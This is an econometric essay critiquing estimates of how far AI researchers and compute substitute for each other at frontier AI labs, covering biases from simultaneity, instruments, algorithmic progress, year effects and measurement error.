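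A good reply in defense of price-based estimates is that most of the movement in the relative price comes from compute, and most of the fall in the price of compute comes from better chips. The panel's compute price falls whenever a lab moves to a faster chip, and labs' demand for compute in a given year does little to explain why Nvidia's H100 is faster than its A100. Rigid supply also doesn't dampen the supply shock from a faster chip, because if each chip does twice as many operations, the supply of compute doubles even when factories can't make more chips. If such shocks made up 95% of the total variance, a true σ of 1.2 would be estimated as 1.09 with *s* = 1 and 1.13 with *s* = 0.14.

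The reply is weaker for wages and chip rents, which are parts of the relative price that do respond to demand. Chip rents respond because Nvidia is dominant enough to raise its prices when labs badly need chips. The responses of wages and rents both bias the estimate toward complementarity. Chip improvement also reaches all labs at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the industry.

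### Discounts, productivity, rationing and slow hiring

Large buyers often pay less per unit, so a lab that wants more compute for reasons unrelated to price also gets it more cheaply. This biases the estimate toward substitution, but only modestly for plausible discounts. For example, if doubling an order cuts the unit price by 7% and demand shocks vary as much as the other causes of price changes, a true σ of 0.8 yields an estimate of 0.89.

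In the four-lab panel, discounts work differently because the compute price is a market rent rather than what each lab paid. If the measured relative price rose tenfold while growing discounts cut the labs' real compute price by a further 30%, a true σ of 1 would be estimated as 1.15. The reader of the first draft also worried that deals such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic may not involve compute at market prices. The two economists agreed that bulk discounts could bias their estimate and said that data on Nvidia's discounts would help.

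Whitfill and Wu's own example of endogeneity, a gain in researcher productivity that raises both wages and compute per head, also points toward substitution, but only under certain conditions. If each researcher becomes *B* times as productive, the CES function adds a term to the estimating equation:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln B$$

When σ is below 1, a more productive researcher needs more compute, as in the example. If σ is 0.5, productivity doubles, wages rise by 41% and nothing else changes, the estimate is 1.5. When σ is above 1, labs use the more productive researchers in place of chips, so the extra term is negative. With σ = 2, the same changes give an estimate of 0. The bias is toward substitution at every σ only if the gain favors compute in particular, as with software that lets one researcher supervise many more experiments.

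Rationing usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a new chip halves the price of compute and σ is 1.2, so that a lab wants 2.3 times as much compute per researcher. If the supplier has a waiting list and the lab gets only 1.5 times as much, an economist using the listed price would estimate σ at 0.58. The true price of compute to this lab is higher than the listed price, so the economist mistakes a shortage for an unwillingness to substitute. The bias is toward complementarity if shortages are worst when the listed price is lowest, which is likely just after a better chip launches. If shortages eased as prices fell, the bias would be toward substitution.

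Slow hiring matters more for labs that double in size every year. Ackerberg and colleagues warn that the usual cost-minimization conditions fail when firms face adjustment costs. They worry mainly about capital, but a fast-growing lab may well be slower to add people, since someone has to interview, train and manage them. Suppose σ is 0.8 and the price of researchers relative to compute doubles, so the lab wants 1.74 times as much compute per researcher. If the compute arrives on time but the lab has hired only 80% of the staff it wants, compute per researcher is 2.18 times the old level and the estimated σ is 1.12, which makes complements look like substitutes. Slow delivery of data centers would bias the estimate downward instead.

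The reader of the draft thought this kind of problem was distorting the estimates. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, which makes researchers about 2.5 times as important at the margin. A cost-minimizing lab would then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. He put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and suggested that onboarding and management capacity might limit hiring more than wages do. That constraint would have affected OpenAI and Anthropic most since 2021.

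The economists replied by citing a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. That reduces the discrepancy to a factor of about 3.6, if one accepts the reader's guesses about output, which he made without data. A constant discrepancy would not bias the estimate, because the lab's fixed effect absorbs it. But if hidden hiring costs grew from nothing to a factor of 3.6 while the measured relative price rose tenfold, the estimate would be 1.55 times the true σ, and the estimate of 2.58 for raw compute would imply a true σ of 1.66. The economists accepted that adjustment costs would bias their estimate, and proposed adding the previous year's headcount as a control. That would capture some of the delay in adjustment, but each lab's first observation would be lost.

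Labs may also hire *more* researchers than would minimize their costs. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established firms recruit researchers partly to drive up wages for potential competitors. If AI labs do this, wages are high when compute per researcher is low, which biases the estimate toward complementarity. The evidence for such hiring comes from American industry as a whole, not from AI labs.

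### Local wages as an instrument

An instrumental variable *z* affects the compute–labor ratio only through the relative price. Economists then use just the part of the price that *z* predicts, to isolate price changes that are unrelated to the error term. Griliches thought input prices would rarely work as instruments in research on R&D, because good data are scarce and the prices tend to move together over time.

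Whitfill and Wu use the local wage of skilled workers, converted at the exchange rate, as an instrument. They argue that a lab has to pay more when skilled workers in its area earn more, and that local wage trends are unlikely to change a global company's research technology in the short term. The estimates are 2.77 (standard error 0.31) for raw compute and 0.13 (standard error 0.38) for frontier experiments. Both are about 0.2 higher than the ordinary estimates, well within the margin of error.

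The instrument can correct for bias from shocks to a single lab. If DeepMind starts a compute-heavy project and outbids its rivals for a few specialists, its own wage bill changes but the pay of skilled workers across London hardly does. The instrument can also correct for bias from errors in a lab's wage figures, as long as the local wage data don't share them.

It can't deal with a shock to the whole industry. For the instrument to fail, local wages don't need to change the technology of AI research. It is enough that a third factor drives both. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where an AI boom raises the pay of skilled workers generally, and the same boom leads labs to use more compute per researcher. The instrumental estimate then tends to

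$$\sigma+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,p)}$$

Suppose that when local wages are 1% higher, the relative price is 4% higher and, for reasons unrelated to prices, compute per head is also 4% higher. The estimate of σ is then too high by 1, so an estimate of 2.77 would mean a true σ of 1.77.

It would be suspicious if the relative price rose by 4% for each 1% rise in local wages, because a 1% wage increase can raise the ratio of wages to compute prices by only about 1%. The rest would have to come from chips that happened to get cheaper while local wages rose. The instrument would then reflect the passage of time as much as the cost of hiring, along with any hidden hiring costs or discounts that grew over the same years. The similarity between the instrumental and ordinary estimates could therefore mean either that simultaneity is a minor problem or that local wages have the same problem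 as the labs' own prices. Whitfill and Wu write that they are still thinking about better instruments.

The most credible part of the instrument is probably the exchange rate. When the pound falls, researchers in London become cheaper relative to chips priced in dollars, and AI research has almost no influence on the pound. But DeepMind and DeepSeek are the only labs in the sample outside the United States, and DeepSeek has only two years of data.

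## Trends shared by the whole industry

Between 2014 and 2024, computing got cheaper, AI researchers' pay rose, algorithms improved and the largest training runs grew by several orders of magnitude. These changes happened at every lab at about the same time. A price-based estimate attributes the whole rise in compute per researcher to cheaper computing and higher pay. If better algorithms or larger models also changed how much compute a researcher could use, the estimate is wrong. Firm fixed effects don't correct this error, because they remove only what stays the same over time at each lab.

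### Efficiency terms in the price-based equation

Economists use the term "biased technical change" for progress that makes one input more efficient relative to the other. Let $A_K$ be the efficiency of compute, meaning how much useful experimentation a lab gets from one arithmetic operation, and let $A_H$ be the efficiency of a researcher. Putting $A_KK$ and $A_HH$ into the CES function in place of *K* and *H*, and minimizing cost as before, gives

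$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(\sigma-1)\ln\frac{A_K}{A_H}$$

The sign of the last term depends on σ because a more efficient algorithm has two opposing effects. Each experiment needs fewer chips, but the lab therefore wants to run more experiments. The increase in experiments outweighs the saving in chips if researchers and compute are substitutes, the reverse is true if they are complements, and the two effects cancel at σ = 1.

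Suppose that every year the price of researchers relative to compute doubles and compute per researcher quadruples. An economist who ignored changes in efficiency would report an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2, but other values fit equally well if efficiency can change.

| σ | Yearly change in compute's relative efficiency that fits the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | falls by three quarters |
| 0.5 | falls by seven eighths |
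| 1.5 | doubles |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | falls by 29% |

Each row fits the data exactly, and another fifty years of the same trends wouldn't help to choose between them. The data rule out only σ = 1, and even that would fit if the weight γ changed over time.

In *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (1978), Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that without some assumption about technical change, a complete record of one economy's inputs, output and prices is compatible with any elasticity of substitution. Oberfield and Raval, whose estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing is often borrowed for AI research, conclude that identifying the elasticity requires price movements that are independent of the bias in technical change. For AI labs, that means a change in wages or chip prices that doesn't coincide with a change in algorithms or model size.

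The usual alternative is to assume that each input's efficiency follows a smooth curve and estimate the production function and the price equations together. McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, tested this approach on simulated data and found conditions under which it recovers both σ and the bias. It has worked less well on real data. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, applied it to Canada's official productivity accounts for 1961–2012, which they considered better suited than the American and European data used in earlier work. The fit peaked at several different sets of parameter values, and they could not convincingly separate σ from the efficiency trends. They had 52 years of data and a reliable measure of output, whereas the AI panel has at most 11 years for any lab, and no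 one has a comparable measure of research output.

### The size and direction of the bias

The efficiency term biases the estimate to the extent that it moves with the relative price. Let *b* be the percentage by which compute's relative efficiency rises when the relative price rises by 1%. One need not cause the other. With steady trends, *b* is simply the ratio of their growth rates. The regression then gives a slope of σ + *b*(σ − 1). Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

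$$\hat\sigma-1=(\sigma-1)(1+b)$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimate. The trend multiplies the distance between σ and 1 by the factor 1 + *b*.

| *b* | Estimate if true σ is 0.7 | Estimate if true σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

If *b* is positive, the estimate exaggerates how far σ is from 1 but stays on the correct side of 1. If *b* is between −1 and 0, the estimate is biased toward 1. If *b* is below −1, complements look like substitutes and vice versa.

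At *b* = −1, labs' budget split never changes, and an economist who ignores efficiency estimates σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) whatever its true value. Something like this may have happened in research on the wider economy. In *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that assuming equal efficiency growth for capital and labor tends to pull the estimate toward 1 when the two rates actually differ. Under that assumption, if income shares are stable while capital per worker keeps rising, only σ near 1 can fit. They note that another economist had used this argument to explain a widely cited finding of Cobb–Douglas in American manufacturing. When they let the two efficiencies grow at different rates in US data for 1952–2009, their estimate of σ was well below 1.

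### Algorithmic progress as an omitted variable

Algorithmic progress is the most obvious reason for *b* to be positive at AI labs, but Whitfill and Wu's main raw compute regression leaves it out. When they corrected for it by assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's robustness check with differently calculated compute prices has the same figures and is almost certainly the same correction.

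This result is puzzling, because the formula implies that a positive *b* can't move an estimate across 1. The likely explanation is a mistake in the correction. In the discussion of the draft, the economists added algorithmic efficiency to the relative price but not to the quantity of compute. It belongs in both:

$$\ln\frac{A_KK}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{A_Kw}{r}$$

Correcting only the price flattens the fitted line regardless of the value of σ. The paper's note on the robustness check also describes a change only to prices. In the same check, the estimate from the frontier experiments model moves slightly, from −0.10 to −0.13, although algorithmic efficiency should cancel out of that model.

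The published numbers are enough for a rough repair. The corrected log price moved 2.58/0.89, or about 2.9, times as far as the original. If both grew steadily, algorithmic efficiency accounts for the other 1.9, so *b* is about 1.9. The formula then gives

$$\sigma=1+\frac{2.58-1}{1+1.9}\approx1.55$$

If *b* is taken as known, the larger of the two standard errors shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.66 to about 0.23, so the estimate stays the same number of standard errors above 1. Algorithmic progress makes researchers and compute look like stronger substitutes than they are, but accounting for it doesn't turn them into complements. The 0.89 is therefore much weaker evidence against the raw compute result than it first appears.

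By the same arithmetic, the relative price rose about 1.7-fold a year. Given this figure, the corrected σ depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. Besides the tenfold estimate for all of model development, Cunningham and colleagues list lower estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. One is threefold a year, and another is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

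| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *b* | σ implied by the estimate of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.91 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.7 | 1.59 |
| 3-fold | 2.0 | 1.53 |
| 10-fold | 4.2 | 1.30 |

The slower rates may be the relevant ones if most experiments are small. Better software has also made researchers more efficient. This lowers *b*, because only compute's efficiency relative to researchers' efficiency matters. If researchers' efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year while algorithms' efficiency tripled, *b* would be about 1.3 and σ about 1.7.

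The correction also assumes that algorithmic gains that reduce the compute needed to train or run models also reduce the compute needed for experiments. This is plausible when an experiment is a small training run that tests a change in a model's design. It is less certain for other kinds of experiment, and readers of the draft disagreed about how closely the two kinds of efficiency move together.

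If better algorithms make experiments and AI researchers more efficient at the same rate, σ matters less for an intelligence explosion than the earlier conditions suggested. Those conditions held experiment compute fixed while better algorithms multiplied the number of AI researchers. But if an algorithm twice as good also doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, both inputs double. With constant returns, research effort then doubles at any σ, and progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, even if the inputs are strong complements. The economists accepted this point for the raw compute model. It fails if experiments gain efficiency much more slowly than AI researchers do, because the slower-growing input limits research effort when the inputs are complements.

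### When experiments grow with the frontier

Algorithmic progress may not let labs run more useful experiments if they use it to build more capable models and then have to test ideas at the new scale. The frontier experiments model assumes this, and defines the number of experiments as *xK*/*T*. The efficiency of a unit of compute is then *x*/*T*, which falls as training runs grow. Better algorithms do not change the number of experiments, because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute in the same proportion.

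With *x* constant, *b* is minus the growth of training compute divided by the growth of the relative price. Turning a true σ of −0.10 into the raw compute estimate of 2.58 requires

$$2.58-1=(-0.10-1)(1+b)$$

which gives *b* = −2.44. If training compute grew 2.44% for every 1% rise in the relative price, the two results would be compatible, and the raw compute regression would be mistaking the growth of experiments for substitution. But this is only arithmetic on two estimates from the same data. Any pair of estimates on opposite sides of 1 can be reconciled by some *b* below −1, so the calculation isn't independent evidence that experiments have to grow.

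The panel's headcounts also contradict this value of *b*. The panel sets research compute at a third of training compute, so the two grow at the same rate. If compute grew 2.44% for each 1% rise in the relative price while compute *per employee* grew 2.58%, headcount must have fallen by 0.14%, but the labs' headcounts rose.

One can instead apply the frontier experiments model consistently. Let *h* be the percentage by which headcount rose for each 1% rise in the relative price. Training compute then rose by 2.58 + *h*, so the price of a full-size experiment relative to the wage rose by 1.58 + *h*. The number of experiments didn't change, so experiments per employee fell by *h*. If all of these trends were steady, the elasticity is

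$$\sigma=\frac{h}{1.58+h}$$

If the relative price rose 1.7-fold a year, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.25 if headcount grew by a third each year, 0.44 if it doubled and 0.56 if it tripled. At these values researchers and compute are clearly complements, but not the nearly perfect complements that the reported −0.10 suggests. With the number of experiments fixed, unlimited labor would raise research effort by about 70% at σ = 0.44 and equal weights, but not at all if the two were perfect complements.

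Every positive *h* gives a σ between 0 and 1, which means that researchers and compute are complements. If an economist assumes that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, and that useful experiments grow in step with the largest model, complementarity follows from the trends alone.

The second assumption may well be too strong. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* constant, which assumes that labs never get better at predicting from small runs how a large one will behave. If labs did get better, the growth of *x* has to be subtracted from *h* in the formula. If *x* grew a little faster than headcount, the formula gives a negative σ, which is impossible, and the model can't explain how quickly compute per employee rose. The case for complementarity therefore depends partly on how small an experiment can be and still be informative, which labs could measure but the panel doesn't include.

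A lab could also stop scaling up and use better algorithms to train models of the same capability with less and less compute. Useful experiments would then need less compute even in the frontier experiments model. This matters for forecasts that hold the stock of chips fixed, because the growth in training runs that produced a negative *b* in the past could not continue at the same rate.

### The training-compute control

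Whitfill and Wu argued for the frontier experiments model by pointing out that the coefficient on the relative price drops when they control for training compute. But they calculated the outcome variable from training compute, so the coefficient could drop just as far even if the raw compute model were exactly right.

To see this, suppose the true σ is 2.58 and experiments don't need to be anywhere near the frontier. In logs, training compute is compute per employee plus headcount plus a constant. It departs from its trend whenever either of these does. Let *c* be the share of the variance in these departures that comes from compute per employee, and suppose the departures of headcount are unrelated to those of compute per employee. A regression that includes training compute then gives it a coefficient of *c* and gives the relative price a coefficient of

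$$\sigma-c(\sigma+h)$$

With σ = 2.58, *h* = 1 and *c* = 0.75, this is −0.10. A value of *c* this high is plausible because training compute jumps when a lab trains a new flagship model, while headcount changes more smoothly. The two reported estimates are therefore what one could expect if researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

The untested restriction that the coefficients on the relative price and on training compute sum to 1 could distinguish the frontier experiments model from this alternative. The paper's tables omit the coefficient on training compute, *c*, but one can calculate it for a given *h*. Leaving training compute out of the regression raises the price coefficient by *c* times the slope from regressing training compute on the relative price, so 2.58 = −0.10 + *c*(2.58 + *h*). If *h* is 1, *c* is 0.75 and the two coefficients sum to 0.65. They sum to less than 1 for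 any positive *h*.

The shortfall is evidence against the frontier experiments model, but the coefficients are imprecise enough that it could be due to chance. The economists have posted their main data file, so estimating the model with the restriction imposed would be easy, though headcount would still be the only outcome.

### A decade of growth without a stall

Some people have tried to settle the question by comparing how much the inputs have grown, without running a regression. A commenter on Forethought's research note estimated that in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labor by three or perhaps four. He argued that if the two were strong complements, then either researchers were nearly useless in 2012 because they had so little compute,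 or extra compute is nearly useless today, and neither seems true.

Suppose research effort follows a CES function in which a 1% increase in either compute or labor raised effort by 0.5% in 2012, and compute has since grown 4.5 orders of magnitude more than labor. At σ = 0.7, another 1% of compute would now raise research effort by only about 0.01%, and a cost-minimizing lab would spend about 1% of its research budget on compute. At σ = 0.83, it would spend 11%. Based on its reported spending, OpenAI's actual share in 2024 was 59%. The note's author found this argument compelling and became more confident that σ for raw compute is above 0.83.

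He replied that the argument is much weaker for near-frontier experiments. He guessed that their number had fallen slightly, because labs had scaled up their largest training runs faster than their total compute. He also thought the effective supply of labor had risen only about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At σ = 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor with the same number of experiments multiplies research effort by 2.4, and another 1% of labor still adds 0.27% to research effort. Researchers would be short of compute but still useful, which is how labs describe their situation.

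The commenter's argument and the reply assume different trends in efficiency. The commenter assumed that a unit of compute is as useful for research as it was in 2012, so *b* is zero. The reply requires useful experiments to have grown enormously in size, which makes *b* strongly negative. Growth in the inputs can't show which assumption is right, for the same reason that it can't identify σ in a regression.

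The lack of a stall in algorithmic progress is good evidence against strong complementarity between labor and *raw* compute with no change in efficiency, but weak evidence about experiments. Forethought's note argued that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. But effort can rise while the number of experiments stays flat, as the 2.4-fold increase shows. Whether that rise in effort would have been enough to keep progress steady depends on how quickly new ideas were getting harder to find.

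### Spurious regression

Regressing one steadily growing series on another gives the ratio of their growth rates, even if the two are unrelated. If the relative price rose 1.7-fold a year, the slope of 2.58 means that compute per employee rose about fourfold a year. Regressing log compute per employee on the log of any series that grew steadily by 10% a year would give a slope of about 15 and a close fit. The raw compute regression's R² of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that labs were responding to prices.

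Economists call this a spurious regression when the series are unrelated. It can also occur without a steady trend, if both series drift, with each year starting from where the last one ended. A single unusual event then affects many observations in a row, and a standard error that treats the years as independent is far too small. Standard errors that allow for correlation within each lab are meant to correct this, but they work poorly with so few labs.

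One check is to compare yearly changes. If labs respond to prices, compute per employee should rise fastest in the years when the relative price rises fastest. Stewart and Li tested the Canadian series for drift and found that growth rates of output and of payments to capital and labor fluctuated around stable averages. They couldn't rule out drift in the shares of output going to capital and to labor, which closely correspond to the budget split that identifies σ. Eleven years of data from one lab are too few for such a test to be informative. Using yearly changes would also magnify errors in the data, especially where a lab's training compute is carried over from the previous year.

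Finding a real long-run relationship between two trending series, one in which departures from the fitted line are temporary, would not solve the problem of biased technical change. If algorithmic efficiency rose in proportion to the relative price, compute per employee would follow the price closely for decades, and the slope would still mismeasure how far researchers and compute substitute for each other.

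### Year effects

The standard remedy for shared trends is to add year effects, a separate constant for each year that applies to every lab. The regression then compares how labs differ within a year, after allowing for their lasting differences. This removes any efficiency trend that all labs share, whatever its shape, and any boom that affects them all equally. Year effects would not remove differences in algorithmic progress between labs, or one lab's decision to scale up its models faster than the others. None of the regressions in Whitfill and Wu's tables includes year effects.

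Year effects would also remove most of the useful variation in compute prices. Labs rent similar chips from a few cloud companies, so year effects would absorb chip improvements, the source of price variation that best protects the estimate against simultaneity.

Once industry-wide trends are removed, the remaining differences in compute prices would come mainly from the cloud provider and chips that the economists assigned to each lab, partly by guesswork. The remaining differences in wages would come partly from differences in the labs' sources of pay data. The early years would contribute little. Only DeepMind has data for 2014, so that year would drop out, and for most of the period before 2022 the estimate would depend on the gap between DeepMind and OpenAI.

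Suppose 95% of the variance in the log relative price is common to all labs. Removing it with year effects would make the standard error about 4.5 times as large, other things equal. The smaller standard error on the raw compute estimate would then rise from 0.34 to about 1.5, and an estimate of 2.58 would be compatible with a true σ of 0.5. The standard error would grow less if year effects also removed much of the unexplained variation in compute per employee.

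## Errors in headcount, compute and prices

Adding year effects leaves little real variation in prices, so errors in the data matter more. Random errors in prices bias the estimate of σ toward complementarity, but errors that grow over time can bias it in either direction.

### Random error in the relative price

Suppose the measured log relative price equals the true one plus random error. Let *V* be the variance of the true log price and *N* the variance of the error. Labs respond only to the true price, so the error spreads out the measured prices without changing the compute–labor ratio. The estimated slope tends to

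$$\sigma\,\frac{V}{V+N}$$

which is always closer to zero than σ. With firm fixed effects, *V* is the variance around each lab's own average, so the damage depends on how much the price moved during the years observed.

Uncertainty about chip rents gives a rough idea of *N*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an 80% chance that the Nvidia chips used by two Chinese labs rented for between $1.50 and $3 an hour. If every rent in the panel is that uncertain, the error in its logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.27. For a lab whose relative price rises 1.7-fold a year, the rate inferred earlier from the published estimates, this error makes up 2.5% of the measured variance with 11 years of data and 28% with three. If year effects removed 95% of the measured variance, the error's share would rise to about half even in the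 11-year series, and a true σ of 2 would be estimated as about 1.

Random error in prices may also explain part of the fall in the raw compute estimate from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020. If prices followed steady trends, their true variance around lab averages in the later sample is about a fifth of that in the full panel. Price data that were typically off by 50% would then lower the estimate to about 2.05. To explain the whole fall, prices would typically have to be off by a factor of two, which is a large error even for guesses.

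The larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report don't correct this bias. They come from adding simulated noise to data that are already noisy, which shows how much the estimate could vary but also pulls the simulated estimates further toward zero. The paper omits the average of the simulated estimates, which would help to correct the bias. For example, if adding noise as large as the original error lowered their average from 2.58 to 2.30, the formula would imply a true σ of about 2.9.

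### Bounds from the reverse regression

Random error in the compute–labor ratio makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the error is unrelated to the price. An economist can use this asymmetry by running the regression in reverse, with the relative price as the outcome, and taking the reciprocal of the slope. Errors in the price are now harmless, while errors in the ratio flatten the reverse slope and so make its reciprocal too large. In a large sample the reverse estimate tends to

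$$\sigma+\frac{U}{\sigma V}$$

where *U* is the variance of everything besides the price that moves the measured ratio. If random error is the only problem, the true σ lies between the two estimates.

The reverse estimate equals the ordinary estimate divided by R², so calculating it doesn't require the data. The DeepMind-only regression has a slope of 2.30 and an R² of 0.82, which gives a reverse estimate of 2.80. The true σ would be 2.30 if all the scatter around the line came from the compute–labor ratio, and 2.80 if it all came from errors in the price. Both values exceed 1, so random measurement error alone can't explain a finding that researchers and compute are substitutes, though with only 11 observations, chance could still have a large effect on the estimate.

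The other regressions include fixed effects, which may account for some of their R², so dividing an estimate by its R² gives only a minimum for the upper bound on σ. This minimum is 3.01 for the main raw compute estimate and 2.64 for the sample from 2020 on. It is 1.02 for the estimate with differently calculated compute prices, so random error could have turned a σ slightly above 1 into the reported 0.89 even without the likely mistake in the price correction.

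### Headcount errors on both sides

For 13 lab-years, Whitfill and Wu calculated the wage by dividing total staff spending by headcount, so an error in headcount affects both sides of the equation. If PitchBook's figure is 20% too high, compute per employee and the wage both come out 17% too low. Such errors make the two move together even if the lab never responds to prices, a problem economists call division bias.

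Let *E* be the variance of the error in log headcount. The error adds *E* to the covariance of the ratio and the price and also to the variance of the price, so the slope tends to

$$\frac{\sigma V+E}{V+E}$$

With division bias, the estimated elasticity is a weighted average of the true σ and 1, so the bias can't make complements look like substitutes or the reverse. If the error makes up 10% of the measured price variance, a true σ of 2.5 is estimated as 2.35 and a true σ of 0.5 as 0.55.

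Headcount errors weaken the bounds for DeepMind, whose wages are payroll divided by headcount in ten of its 11 years. The reverse regression gives an upper bound only if errors in the ratio and the price are unrelated, and here a headcount error affects both. When headcount errors are large compared with the rest of the scatter, the reverse estimate can fall below σ. The lower bound of 2.30 still holds, because both kinds of random error pull the ordinary estimate down when researchers and compute are substitutes.

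Timing could produce such an error. Staff spending is totaled over a year, but headcount is measured on a single date. If a lab doubles its staff steadily over the year, its year-end headcount is 39% above the year's average. If growth later slows to 20% a year, the gap shrinks to 9%. Dividing annual staff spending and compute by year-end headcount would therefore make wages and compute per employee both appear to rise an extra 27% as growth slowed.

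A similar link can arise between compute and its price. Someone who estimates a model's training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run might assume the lab's chips were faster than they were. This overstates compute and understates its price, which also pulls the estimated elasticity of substitution toward 1. Estimating compute from the model's size and amount of training data avoids this problem.

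### Errors in training compute and the negative estimate

The frontier experiments model is more sensitive to random error because it controls for training compute, which rose along with the relative price. Suppose training compute accounts for 80% of the variance in the measured price and error makes up 10%. Controlling for training compute leaves 20% of the variance, half of which is error, so the estimate of σ is half its true value.

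Errors in training compute can even make the estimated σ negative. They make training compute a weaker control, so the regression attributes some of the headcount growth that accompanied rising training compute to the higher relative price of researchers. Under the one-third rule, the estimated σ is *minus* the effect of this price on headcount, so it comes out too low.

To put a number on this, assume the frontier experiments model is correct and the price has no error. Let *m* be the share of error in the variation of log training compute that the price doesn't explain. Let θ be the percentage by which training compute rises when the relative price rises by 1%. The estimate then tends to

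$$\sigma(1-m\theta)$$

If headcount rose by 1% for each 1% rise in the relative price, θ is 3.58, and the estimate is negative when *m* is above 0.28. At *m* = 0.35, a true σ of 0.39 would produce the reported estimate of −0.10. Errors this large are plausible because the panel repeats the previous year's training compute whenever a lab released no major model.

These errors would also keep the coefficients on price and training compute from summing to 1. The previous section treated this shortfall as evidence against the frontier experiments model, but it could instead reflect poor data on training compute. The model would still imply that researchers and compute are complements, but not nearly perfect ones.

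### Errors that grow over time

Fixed effects absorb a constant error, but an error correlated with the relative price changes the estimated slope. Unlike random error, it can make complements look like substitutes.

Suppose the measured log relative price rises by *P*. Let $d_q$ be the amount by which the measured log compute–labor ratio rises too much, and $d_p$ the same for the measured log price. If everything changes steadily,

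$$\sigma=\frac{P\hat\sigma-d_q}{P-d_p}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimate. The table applies this formula to four possible errors in the raw compute regression. The measured log price rises by 3 in each case, which is about a 20-fold increase in the relative price.

| Change that the data miss | Estimate if true σ is 0.8 | Estimate if true σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' share of staff halves | 0.57 | 1.77 |
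| Salary's share of total pay halves | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| Ratio of research to training compute triples | 0.43 | 1.63 |
| Chips' average utilization halves | 0.62 | 1.54 |

If product and sales staff make up a growing share of a lab's headcount, the number of researchers appears to grow faster than it did. Compute per researcher then appears to grow too slowly, which biases the estimate toward complementarity. This problem is most likely at labs that started selling products during the period. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that labs track their number of researchers, excluding business staff and people building products on existing AI systems. They expect this to be fairly easy because human resources departments already keep the records.

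If the wage is calculated from payroll, the new staff also distort the measured price of researchers. Suppose researchers earn twice as much as other staff and their share of the workforce falls from 80% to 40%. The average wage then falls by 22% relative to a researcher's wage, so the measured price of researchers relative to compute rises too little. This raises the estimate, offsetting part of the bias from the headcount error. With both errors, the estimate would be 0.85 if the true σ were 1, and 2.59 if it were 2.6, so the two errors together hardly matter if the inputs are strong substitutes.

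Stock grants bias the estimate in the opposite direction, toward substitution, if they grew faster than salaries. Where Whitfill and Wu lacked payroll data, they assumed that salary is always 40% of total pay. If its share fell, they underestimated the rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute, and so overestimated how strongly compute per researcher responds to that relative price. If salary's share fell from 40% to 20%, an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of 2.10. Better figures are hard to find. Epoch AI includes stock-based pay in its breakdown of AI companies' spending but can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

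The switch in OpenAI's wage series after 2018 probably biases the estimate in the other direction, toward complementarity. If the researchers whose pay the series then follows earned more than the average employee, the switch makes the relative price appear to jump in 2019 even though no one's pay changed.

The last row of the table concerns utilization, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a lab achieves. The panel's compute prices are calculated as if chips ran at full speed. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts at a task. If labs shifted toward work with lower utilization, the price of useful compute fell more slowly than the price in the panel, which biases the estimate toward complementarity.

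### How much compute goes to research

A reader of the first draft of the four-lab study pointed out that its method vastly underestimates research compute. The method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which he estimated would cost about $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. His cost estimate looks right, since Nvidia H100s costing $2 an hour and running at a quarter of full speed would perform that many operations for about $29 million.

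The economists replied that an error of this kind need not affect the slope. If true research compute is *g* times the measured amount, the estimating equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}-\ln g$$

where *K* is the measured amount. The regression still gives σ if *g* is constant or unrelated to the relative price. They agreed that the gap should make people less certain about the estimate.

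The algebra is correct, but it gives no reason to think that *g* is unrelated to the price. If *g* grew from 3 to 33 while the log relative price rose by 3, the estimate would be 0.8 too low. *g* could have grown like this because Epoch's list covers notable models, and labs may have done more and more work on models and experiments that aren't on it. If *g* shrank instead, the estimate would be too high.

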